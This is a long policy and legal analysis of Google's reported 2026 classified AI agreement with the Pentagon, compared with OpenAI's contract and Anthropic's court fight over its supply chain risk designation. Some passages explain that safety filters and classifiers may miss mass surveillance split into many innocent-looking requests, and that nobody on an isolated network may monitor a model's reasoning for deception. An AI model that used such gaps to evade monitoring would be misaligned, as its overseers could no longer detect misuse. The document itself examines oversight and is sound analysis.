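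The permission and the no-veto clause both depend on what is "lawful", and none of the reported terms specify who decides that. In practice, Pentagon lawyers would decide before an operation. Tillipman writes that under an "any lawful use" standard the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment".

A court might review the question later, but outsiders would have trouble bringing a case. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* lists the obstacles to challenging military uses of AI. A plaintiff must have suffered a personal injury (standing), and the dispute must be far enough along for a court to decide (ripeness). Judges may also treat decisions about war as political questions for Congress and the president. As a party to the contract, Google would have less trouble with standing, but it would first have to identify a term that the Pentagon had broken.

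The word "lawful" gives the Pentagon's lawyers an advantage even though it does not appear in the reported restriction clause. Their view of the law determines, at least at first, whether the permission covers a search and whether Google has given up any veto over it, but not whether the search is domestic mass surveillance.

### What a binding verb would add

The wording "shall not" would have been a promise by the Pentagon, but Tillipman's account of federal contracting suggests that Google would still have had little power to stop the Pentagon from breaking it.

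Under an ordinary federal contract, the government can end the work for its own convenience or order changes to it. The Contract Disputes Act protects the supplier, but the supplier usually has to keep performing while it pursues a claim, and the remedy is usually money. Tillipman writes that the result may come months or years after the disputed use.

Damages would also be a poor remedy for Google's complaint. The Pentagon would presumably have paid for the service, and the people under surveillance would have suffered most of the harm. Google could claim that the misuse had driven away staff or customers, but it would have to prove the link, probably with classified evidence. A ruling on what the clause means might be more useful. The Department of Energy's text defines a contract claim to include a demand for "interpretation of contract terms", so a supplier under the ordinary rules could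 seek such a ruling without quantifying its loss.

Under an other transaction agreement, Google would have only the remedies it negotiated, and nobody has reported any. A firm ban with no procedure for enforcing it could be harder to use than a narrower ban that let Google demand a prompt answer from a named official.

Google could lose even a good claim if proving misuse of Gemini meant revealing an intelligence programme. In General Dynamics v. United States (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from resolving a contractor's defence, the court should leave both sides where they were before the lawsuit. Google's case could therefore end without a judge deciding whether the Pentagon had broken its promise.

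Google could also try to end the contract. OpenAI relies on this option in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), writing that it "could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms". The clearest practical difference between the two verbs is that "should not" probably gives Google no violation to cite, so a right to terminate for breach would not help it.

Tillipman doubts that termination protects much, because it withdraws the technology only after the contested use has occurred. She also cites a Washington Post report that the military had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. A company that ended a contract during a war might therefore have to keep supplying the service.

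### One search under three wordings

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location records for 50 million phones in the United States. It has Gemini flag every owner whose movements look suspicious, and nobody checks the results. Assume that this counts as domestic mass surveillance, that Pentagon lawyers consider it lawful, and that Google finds out.

| Wording | Breach? | Who could complain | What they could obtain |
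|---|---|---|---|
| "should not be used" (Google) | Probably not | Google and members of Congress, but not through a contract claim | An explanation, publicity, or Google's refusal to renew |
| "shall not be intentionally used" (OpenAI) | Probably, though the Pentagon could dispute intent and lawfulness | OpenAI | Termination, by OpenAI's account; anything else depends on its contract |
| "shall not be used" (hypothetical) | Yes | The supplier | Termination, money or a ruling on the clause, if its contract provides for them |

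Under Google's wording, the Pentagon could admit that a search was domestic mass surveillance and still deny a breach. If a court read "should" as the procurement rules define it, the Pentagon would need a reason to depart from the expected course, and looking for foreign agents would probably be enough.

OpenAI's wording is considerably better for this example. Its amended contract names domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" as something for which the system "shall not be intentionally used". A second sentence gives the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal information. Location records from a data broker closely fit that description. The restriction also lacks the word "mass", so deliberately tracking one American would violate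 it.

The Pentagon could still argue that it was looking for spies and that the ordinary Americans in the data were incidental. Tillipman warns that without a definition of domestic surveillance, the word "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* also raises the question of how the clause treats incidental collection within large datasets. The argument would be good if the office had bought records of phones abroad and a few belonged to American travellers. It is much weaker here because the office chose to examine every phone in a domestic dataset.

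The Pentagon could also rely on the opening words of OpenAI's clause, "Consistent with applicable laws". The digital rights group EFF objects to this phrase because of how the government interprets it, and Tillipman reads it as leaving the interpretation to the Pentagon. If the clause allowed any lawful search, the office would not be in breach. But the government already considered buying this kind of data lawful, so the sentence about purchased data would then restrict almost nothing. OpenAI could fairly argue that the parties added that sentence to cover searches that were otherwise legal.

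OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. If the Defense Intelligence Agency had run the search, OpenAI could object to the agency using its services at all, as well as to the search itself.

An unqualified "shall not be used for domestic mass surveillance" would prevent the Pentagon from arguing about intent or lawfulness. It could dispute only whether the search was domestic, mass or surveillance, and the search in this example is clearly all three. The Pentagon would be in breach, but the supplier would still face the limits on remedies that Tillipman describes.

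The 50 million phone owners probably could not sue under any of the contracts, because a court would let them do so only if the parties had meant to give them that right. They could claim that the search violated the Fourth Amendment, but each would have to show that the Pentagon had searched their data, which is very hard to prove when the programme is classified.

A binding verb would probably help them most before the search began, when Pentagon lawyers review proposed operations. If the contract said "shall not", a lawyer could tell the office that the search would breach it. Under Google's "should not", the lawyer could advise against the search but could not call it a breach.

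## What Google can see and control after deployment

Google could enforce the restriction clause without going to court in five ways: Gemini could refuse a request, a filter could block its answer, Google could find a restricted use in usage logs, staff with security clearance could notice one, or Google could withdraw the service. The reported terms of the April agreement directly address only the filters, and those terms favour the Pentagon.

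| Means | Reported of the April agreement | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | Google says it supplies its commercial models | Whether Google must retrain Gemini to refuse less |
| Filters | Google must help adjust them when the government asks | Whether Google may object, and how quickly it must act |
| Usage logs | Nothing | Whether logs include the text of requests, and who may read them |
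| Cleared staff | Nothing | Whether Google has any on site, and what they may report |
| Withdrawal of service | Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions | Notice periods, and whether the Pentagon could keep using an installed model |

### One request under the safety-settings clause

Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes several layers of safety measures in the commercial version of Gemini. The model is trained to decline some requests. Filters that customers can't change block child sexual abuse material and copied text. Other filters cover categories such as hate, harassment and dangerous content, and customers choose how readily each one blocks an answer. Customers can also write system instructions, which are standing directions for how the model should behave. The classified version may be set up differently.

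Gemini might refuse an officer's request to rank 50 suspected weapons depots for air strikes, even if Pentagon lawyers had approved the operation and the officer would check the list before anyone attacked. This is a realistic problem, because the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes.

The Pentagon would first need to know which layer caused the refusal. If an adjustable filter blocked the answer, someone could loosen it, as customers can do themselves on the commercial product. If the refusal came from Gemini's training, changing the filter wouldn't help. New system instructions might work, but if they didn't, Google would have to train the model further or supply a different one.

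The government would then ask Google for a change, and Google would have to help. The Jerusalem Post paraphrases the clause as a duty to help adjust "safety settings and filters". That wording clearly covers filters and probably system instructions. It is less likely to cover retraining, especially since The Next Web describes the deal as API access "rather than custom model development".

Google could ask whether the restriction clause, which mentions target selection, covers the request. The Pentagon would answer that the officer's review is appropriate human oversight and control. Google would then have little basis for refusing, and the officer would get the list.

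A filter that scans Gemini's answers can recognise a list of targets, but it can't detect whether a person will check the list. If Google relaxes the filter for an officer who will check the list and the new setting stays in place, the filter will also let through a list for the next user, even if nobody reviews it. The reported terms don't specify whether changes expire or apply only to the task that prompted them.

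Filters would be even less useful against domestic mass surveillance. If Gemini searched a year of location records and returned a list of phone numbers, the answer would contain nothing hateful or dangerous for a filter to catch. An office could also split the work into thousands of requests, each resembling ordinary data analysis. Because the standard filters offered little protection against surveillance, the safety-settings clause takes away less than its critics might assume.

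The clause is also less unusual than it sounds, because Google's standard terms for its air-gapped cloud, last modified five days before the signing, already provide for Google to disable or modify safety filters on a customer's instruction. The customer is then "solely responsible" for what the model produces. But the standard terms allow such changes only "if permitted by the Generative AI Service", so Google decides which filters a customer can have changed, whereas the April agreement reportedly requires Google to help when asked. It is unclear whether the standard terms apply to the Pentagon, or whether the agreement has a similar sentence about responsibility.

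### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A disputed document from OpenAI's contract file suggests that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse requests. The document, labelled P00003, expands OpenAI's 2025 contract and lists the "testing, evaluation, and refinement" of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI would deliver. It defines these as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept found no description of the requests the models were supposed to accept.

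OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this was the final text. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company "has never agreed" to such language, and Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

There is some evidence against them besides the confirmation that the government's lawyer gave and then retracted. A separate form, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a document numbered P00003. But a draft and a final version could share that number, so the form doesn't establish which text OpenAI accepted. The February 27 contract update, which covers classified networks, has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models", but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

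The dispute matters less for understanding Google's position, because OpenAI itself says that the Pentagon proposed the language and that OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon was therefore asking at least one supplier for models that rarely refuse, in line with Hegseth's January preference for models without usage restrictions.

Nobody has found the phrase in Google's contract. The safety-settings clause could serve the same purpose more gradually, since Google would deliver its ordinary model and then help remove restrictions as the Pentagon ran into them. Google could then learn what the Pentagon is trying to do, if officials have to explain why they want a change, whereas they would have no reason to request changes to a model built to refuse almost nothing.

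### API access on an isolated network

Google said it was giving the Pentagon API access, and a spokesperson repeated this to Bloomberg. That sounds reassuring because a customer's software usually sends each API request over the internet to the supplier's servers, and the supplier can scan requests, keep records and block an account.

Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who says in Fortune that he spent two months trying to prevent the deal, thinks the assurance is misleading. He infers that a commander on a mission would not send secret questions to Google's ordinary data centres. He guesses that Google instead installs servers in a government computing cluster with no connection back to the company, and that military software sends its requests to those servers. The Pentagon would then have "API access only", but Google would see none of the requests.

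Turner did not have a description of the actual installation, and Google has not published one. However, Google sells a product very close to what he describes, the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. It needs no connection to Google's public cloud and is "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", according to a Google data sheet. Google's product overview says customers bring the software in on a portable storage device, such as an external hard drive.

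Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed on April 20, 2026, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services with provisional authorisation at Impact Level 6. A week before the signing, Google was therefore authorised to offer Gemini on an isolated network for material up to Secret. The Pentagon might have chosen another arrangement, especially for more sensitive networks, but any Level 6 service has to be separate from Google's commercial systems.

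Under Google's standard terms for the air-gapped cloud, customers can reach the generative models on its AI platform only through an API and "may not download any part of such models". If the April agreement works the same way, the Pentagon couldn't copy Gemini onto a drone and use it there without a connection. It could still use Gemini to draw up a list of targets or search phone records, because both work through an API.

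### What Google's operators might see

The same standard terms complicate Turner's account. They make the models on the AI platform API available only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". If that applied to the Pentagon, people working for Google would run the servers after Google delivered them.

According to Google's guide to roles on the air-gapped cloud, operators install updates, respond to faults, help customers and monitor "security alerts and logs". The Level 6 authorisation covers audit logging and billing reports, so an operator might see that one office had suddenly sent Gemini a very large amount of work.

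That would be a weak clue, since translating a captured archive could create as much work as searching the phone records of an entire country. To tell them apart, the operator would need to see the requests or the data. A white paper from Google (2025) says that only the customer's top administrator can grant access to customer data. The paper describes monitoring for security threats but mentions no check on whether customers are using AI for a prohibited purpose. Neither document says whether the audit logs contain the text of requests to Gemini.

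Google's documents therefore support Turner's main point that API access doesn't mean Google can see how the Pentagon uses Gemini. But they also suggest that Google might have staff working on the system. A Google operator with a clearance might accidentally learn something about that use while fixing a fault or helping a user whose request had failed.

Even then, the operator could tell Google's executives about a classified operation only if the executives also had clearance and a need to know. An operator who saw a crime could report it to an inspector general. But much of what the restriction clause covers is lawful, and the Pentagon probably wouldn't be breaching the contract, so the operator might have no wrongdoing to report.

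Anthropic has described a similar lack of access. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court in an April 22 brief that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it had no visibility into them and no "kill switch". Newsday reported that Anthropic also said it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks. Anthropic had a strong reason to stress its lack of control, because it was trying to overturn the supply chain risk designation. Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, note that the government claimed the opposite. Google's installation may also differ from Anthropic's, so the brief shows only that a leading supplier can plausibly have no view of classified use.

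Google's current AI principles require it to judge whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Turner asks how Google can do that without knowing what the project is. This is a fair criticism of any review after deployment, though Google could still weigh the likely uses beforehand.

Turner is also concerned about the safety of the model itself. AI companies can look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. He expects that, by default, nobody on an isolated military network would be trained to do this. The Pentagon could train its own staff to do so, but nothing reported about the April agreement shows whether it plans to.

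### OpenAI's safety systems

OpenAI says it kept much more control in its February agreement. By its account, it retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters, trained behaviour and monitoring around a model. It says it will not supply models with "guardrails off", and that it runs and updates classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers by type and can flag prohibited ones. OpenAI says this set-up lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

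If OpenAI's model refused the officer's request in the earlier example, OpenAI would decide whether to change anything, whereas Google would have to help change its model. This is the clearest practical difference between the two deals, and it matters more than the wording of their restrictions if the Pentagon's lawyers and the supplier disagree about a use.

OpenAI also promises that cleared engineers will work with the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". Nobody has reported an equivalent promise in Google's agreement. OpenAI's staff would have the same trouble as Google's in telling uncleared colleagues what they saw, but looking for misuse would be part of their job, and their company would control the software that blocked it.

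The third part of OpenAI's case is that its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so a cloud service can't power one. This is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but much less so for one that stays connected and receives its targets from a model in a data centre. Google's API access might give the same partial protection if it also keeps Gemini off edge devices.

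All of this comes from OpenAI's own description of its contract, which it wrote while publicly defending the deal. OpenAI has not explained how its classifiers would recognise mass surveillance spread over many innocent-looking requests, or what happens if the Pentagon insists that a blocked task is lawful and urgent. OpenAI probably has more control than Google, but outsiders can't check how much it would keep in a serious disagreement with the Pentagon.

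### Withdrawing the service

If Google found out about misuse, it could respond by ending the service. On the commercial internet, a supplier can close an account in seconds. But Google could not remotely shut off a system on an isolated network, and the machines might be in a building the Pentagon controls. Google's staff could stop running the system, but the Pentagon might be able to keep it going for a while with its own people or another contractor.

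Google's standard terms require government customers to stop using its models and delete them once their orders end, but Google would depend on the Pentagon to comply. The terms also let Google suspend AI services immediately if it suspects that a customer is reverse engineering a model or using it to build a competing product. The listed grounds for immediate suspension of AI services do not include domestic surveillance or weapons. The terms also include a separate policy on prohibited uses, but the Pentagon is unlikely to have accepted that policy in full alongside permission for any lawful government purpose.

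Withholding updates would be a slower way to apply pressure. An installed copy of Gemini would keep working without them, but it would gradually fall behind newer models, and the Pentagon has made fast access to new models a priority in its purchasing. Withholding updates wouldn't stop a search that takes an afternoon, but it could give Google leverage in a long dispute.

### The employees' letter

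On April 27, Google employees argued that only refusal would solve these problems. More than 600 had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai by that day, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), published in The Peninsula. They worked at DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared just after noon in Washington. If the reported signing time of 4 p.m. was in any mainland US time zone, the letter was public almost four hours before Google signed.

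The employees wrote in their letter that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. Their main argument was that unless Google rejected all classified work, harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). One of the organisers called classified workloads "by definition opaque". The employees also asked Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and to set up a permanent ethics board that included employees.

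The employees were largely right about what Google could see. The technical documents give no sign that Google would routinely learn how the Pentagon used Gemini, and the reported terms give it no right to find out. But the employees went too far in claiming that refusing classified work was the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with such harms, because refusing would not have guaranteed that. The Pentagon already had Gemini on unclassified systems for all lawful purposes, and location data from a commercial broker need not be classified, so an office could conceivably run a mass surveillance project without using a classified network.

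Refusing would also have protected Google's reputation more than it protected the public, since OpenAI and xAI were already supplying models for classified work. Turner, who signed the letter, didn't think a ban on all classified contracts was the right limit, but he considered it better than none.

### Whether a supplier should be watching

The Pentagon replies that a company should not supervise military operations. Axios reported in February that Hegseth had insisted on unrestricted access to AI models "with no questions asked". According to Axios in April, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic was getting inappropriately involved in how the military used its technology in sensitive operations.

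There are good reasons for this view. Each additional person who can read an attack plan might leak it. A filter that blocks a request at the wrong moment, or an executive who suspends the service during a battle, could get soldiers or civilians killed. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither has similar power over the head of an AI company.

Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. She also worried that private companies were making "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations", including what guardrails should constrain a state's military. On her view, OpenAI's control over its filters offers some protection but also lets a private company make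 decisions that belong to the state.

These objections apply most strongly to a supplier that reads operational requests as they arrive or can cut off the model during a mission, and much less to keeping records for later review. Turner himself says he doesn't want Google's engineers reading what the military is doing. Cleared government inspectors could review the logs and tell Google only whether the Pentagon had used Gemini for either restricted purpose. Nobody has reported such an arrangement in the April agreement.

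## Whether Google could have secured firmer terms

Three of Google's competitors negotiated over the same uses before Google signed. Anthropic insisted on two prohibitions and lost its Pentagon business. xAI and OpenAI both accepted all lawful uses, but OpenAI obtained firmer wording on surveillance than Google later did. Google and the Pentagon have not described their negotiations, so these results are the best guide to what Google might have obtained.

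### Anthropic's refusal

Court records describe Anthropic's talks in far more detail than any published source describes Google's. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's usage policy for military work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those prohibitions as a security risk at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

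The Pentagon changed its position in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael by email that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

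When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" them, according to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account. Google held one of the four $200 million contracts, so it was presumably among those vendors. If Hegseth was right, Google had not yet objected to either use, although Axios had reported that some Google executives were worried. But Hegseth was trying to make Anthropic give in, so he had reason to exaggerate how agreeable its competitors were.

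Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to take Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Hegseth announced the designation on the day of the deadline and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

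Michael kept negotiating after Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day, March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin took this as a sign that the Pentagon did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. The email matters for Google because it suggests officials could accept some contract language on the two disputed uses. Lin did not quote the draft, so it is unclear which side had changed its position.

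### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
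| First ruling | March 26: Lin suspends the designation | April 8: judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Latest known position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Request for a rehearing pending in November |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The government first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude through a "backdoor". It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and relied instead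 on a lack of "trust".

Lin's ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and did not order it to buy from Anthropic.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. As Stanciuc (2026) summarises the reasoning in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing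 military operation overseas. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

The two courts applied different laws and had different concerns. Lin considered whether Anthropic could access and change a deployed model, and found that it could not. Katsas was more concerned that an "overly constrained" model might stop working during an operation. A model can refuse a request because of its training without Anthropic intervening, so both judges could be right about the technology.

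Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

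On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this one. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

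The San Francisco case may not be over either. The March suspension had already led to an appeal, which Anthropic (2026) listed in its Washington brief. After the August ruling, Whitford (2026) wrote in *US judge’s forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word* that further appeals were possible. It is unclear whether the government has filed one.

### What a refusal could cost

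The Washington designation was enough to end Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. By September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic gave Lin evidence that the full set of measures would have been worse, cutting its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut those figures. A loss of $4 billion would be about one per cent of Google's annual revenue, but Google sells far more products to contractors than Anthropic does and could lose more.

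When Google signed on April 27, it knew only the two early rulings. Lin had suspended one designation, and the Washington judges had left the other in force. The Volokh Conspiracy published the Washington order in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), eight days before The Information reported Google's proposal. In it, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Google's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that a company with a good case might still be shut out for months.

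The September ruling has made refusing look riskier than it did in April, because a court has now accepted that rejecting an essential contract term can support a designation. CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the result troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it increases uncertainty for contractors. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

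Google could, however, have refused at less risk than Anthropic did. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on a model that was already on classified networks, whereas Google had no model there. Google could have declined to extend its contract to classified work and kept supplying Gemini for unclassified work, where it had already accepted all lawful purposes. The Washington majority's concerns about interrupted tasks and a disputed operation would not have applied, because Google was not yet providing a classified service.

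A quiet refusal would not have made Google safe. Hegseth threatened Anthropic even though Amodei had offered to help replace Claude, and he could have threatened Google too. Refusing quietly would also have given Google a weaker free-speech claim than Anthropic's, since Lin found that the government was punishing public criticism. Google could still have argued that any designation exceeded the law and that it had received no fair hearing.

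### How OpenAI got firmer wording

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In an internal memo that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's reported safeguards as "safety theater". Public criticism was also severe, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract so that OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans.

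The best evidence that Google could have obtained firmer terms is the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI. About eight weeks before Google accepted "should not", the Pentagon agreed to mandatory language for OpenAI on one of the same two subjects, even though Hegseth's any-lawful-use policy was already in force. OpenAI's chief executive had also asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every supplier, so Google could have requested the same sentence instead of drafting its own.

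OpenAI was in a stronger position than Google would be in April, though. The Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic, and the war with Iran began within hours of OpenAI's announcement, so officials needed to replace Claude quickly. By late April they had two replacements, and a refusal by Google would have inconvenienced them much less.

The Pentagon may also have thought it gave up little by accepting OpenAI's wording, since its lawyers could read the sentence as a promise only to obey the law. Even so, officials would have found it hard to explain refusing Google a sentence they had already accepted from a competitor.

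OpenAI's contract is a less helpful precedent on weapons, because its weapons restriction applies only where law or policy already requires human control. The Pentagon may have been willing to accept a firm but narrow restriction, or a broad one with a weak verb like Google's, but not one that was both broad and firm. If so, Google could have chosen a firm but narrow restriction on surveillance, but would have gained very little from one on weapons.

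xAI had accepted lawful-use terms for classified work in February, and no report mentions any restrictions like the ones Google requested. Whatever Google demanded, the Pentagon would still have had a supplier that asked for less.

### Where Google was strong

Google could afford to lose the deal because its defence target was tiny compared with its revenue. Amodei had far more at stake when he refused. Google could have asked for firmer terms, provided the Pentagon believed it might walk away.

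The Pentagon also wanted several suppliers and already relied on Gemini for GenAI.mil. Designating Google would have meant removing Gemini from that platform while the Pentagon was still replacing Claude, which made the threat less believable. But Hegseth had accepted similar disruption with Anthropic, so Google could not assume he was bluffing.

Other agencies still sought Anthropic's technology after the designation. In April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model suited to cybersecurity. Amodei also discussed the model at the White House, in talks Anthropic described as "productive and constructive". Officials were evidently willing to deal with a company they had denounced if they wanted its technology enough. Google would have needed a product that was similarly hard to replace, but Gemini had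 close competitors.

Google left the $100 million drone-swarm contest after its ethics review, and the Pentagon still signed the April agreement about ten weeks later. This suggests that the Pentagon would tolerate a refusal to build a particular weapon. However, the contest was optional and had other entrants, and Google's withdrawal did not challenge the Pentagon's right to use a model it had bought, which was the issue in Hegseth's objection to Anthropic.

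Google's researchers were another possible source of leverage. While campaigning against the deal, Alex Turner guessed that Sundar Pichai would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but would care about losing a few people who were hard to replace. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of the Gemini project. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean, and Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic.

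In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says he wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed. He guesses that Dean never did, because he would expect such a threat to have led to at least some binding limits in the agreement. The lack of binding limits is weak evidence for this, since Google could have ignored a threat from Dean, or asked for binding limits and been refused by the Pentagon.

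Losing Dean, its chief scientist, would have hurt Google, and that risk might have persuaded the company to reject a weak contract. But it would have given the Pentagon little reason to offer a better one. Some officials already doubted Google's reliability because of its employees, and a public threat by Dean to resign could have added to those doubts.

### Turner's 25-page proposal

Turner used vacation days in March to write his own counteroffer. The following is his account as a participant, and neither Google nor the policy staff he describes have given theirs.

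His proposed contract limits would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not specific targets, but allowed defensive uses such as shooting down missiles. He also wanted audits that would let Google check whether the Pentagon was complying without showing operational details to Google's engineers.

The rest of the proposal concerned Google's own decisions. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body to advise on contracts, with two seats for Google Cloud, the division that wanted the sales. The body could delay a deal by up to ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it, but a yearly report to all of the company's AI employees would disclose any such decision. They could also dissolve the body, but only after giving notice and revealing any unresolved findings that Google was breaking its own rules.

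Turner says that experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal and suggested improvements. On April 1 he sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but warned that an answer would take months. Turner told the senior staff that Google might sign sooner and offered to fly to London to answer questions. He says they never replied.

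He allows that there may have been a legitimate reason he did not know about. The timing was also difficult. Google had been negotiating since at least February, and Turner's draft reached Hassabis less than four weeks before the signing. A large company could not easily have introduced a new contract and a new oversight body that late, even if its managers had supported both.

But Google could have created the review body and the yearly report without the Pentagon's permission, in April or after signing, whatever the contract said. They would not have shown Google how the Pentagon used Gemini, but they would have made it harder for executives to approve a later extension quietly. If Turner's account is accurate, Google missed a chance to strengthen the part of the arrangement it controlled.

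### Why the Pentagon could say no

Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his contract terms and that xAI would have supplied its models regardless. He argues that Google should then have walked away. His argument supports refusing the deal but does not show that better terms were available.

The Pentagon's policy also made concessions difficult for its own negotiators. Hegseth had ordered any-lawful-use language in AI contracts and publicly accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. An official who gave Google an enforceable ban on autonomous weapons two months later would have granted much of what Hegseth had punished Anthropic for requesting. Google's no-veto clause appears to be a response to that dispute.

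Turner thinks Google could have improved its bargaining position by showing independence earlier and forming a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. Late February was probably the best time to try, because neither Google nor OpenAI had signed for classified work. If both had refused, the Pentagon would have been left with xAI. Competitors who agree on which terms to reject may break antitrust law, but each company could have taken the same position separately. After OpenAI signed, Google could no longer leave the Pentagon short of leading models by refusing.

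Google did not publicly support Anthropic either. Turner urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit, arguing that if the designation stood, the government could use the same threat in every later negotiation with Google. Google did not file one, although Microsoft did. Turner also sought outside help. He says that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and longtime opponent of autonomous weapons, agreed on stage at a conference to seek a statement from the association he leads and promised a poll of its members, but that neither happened.

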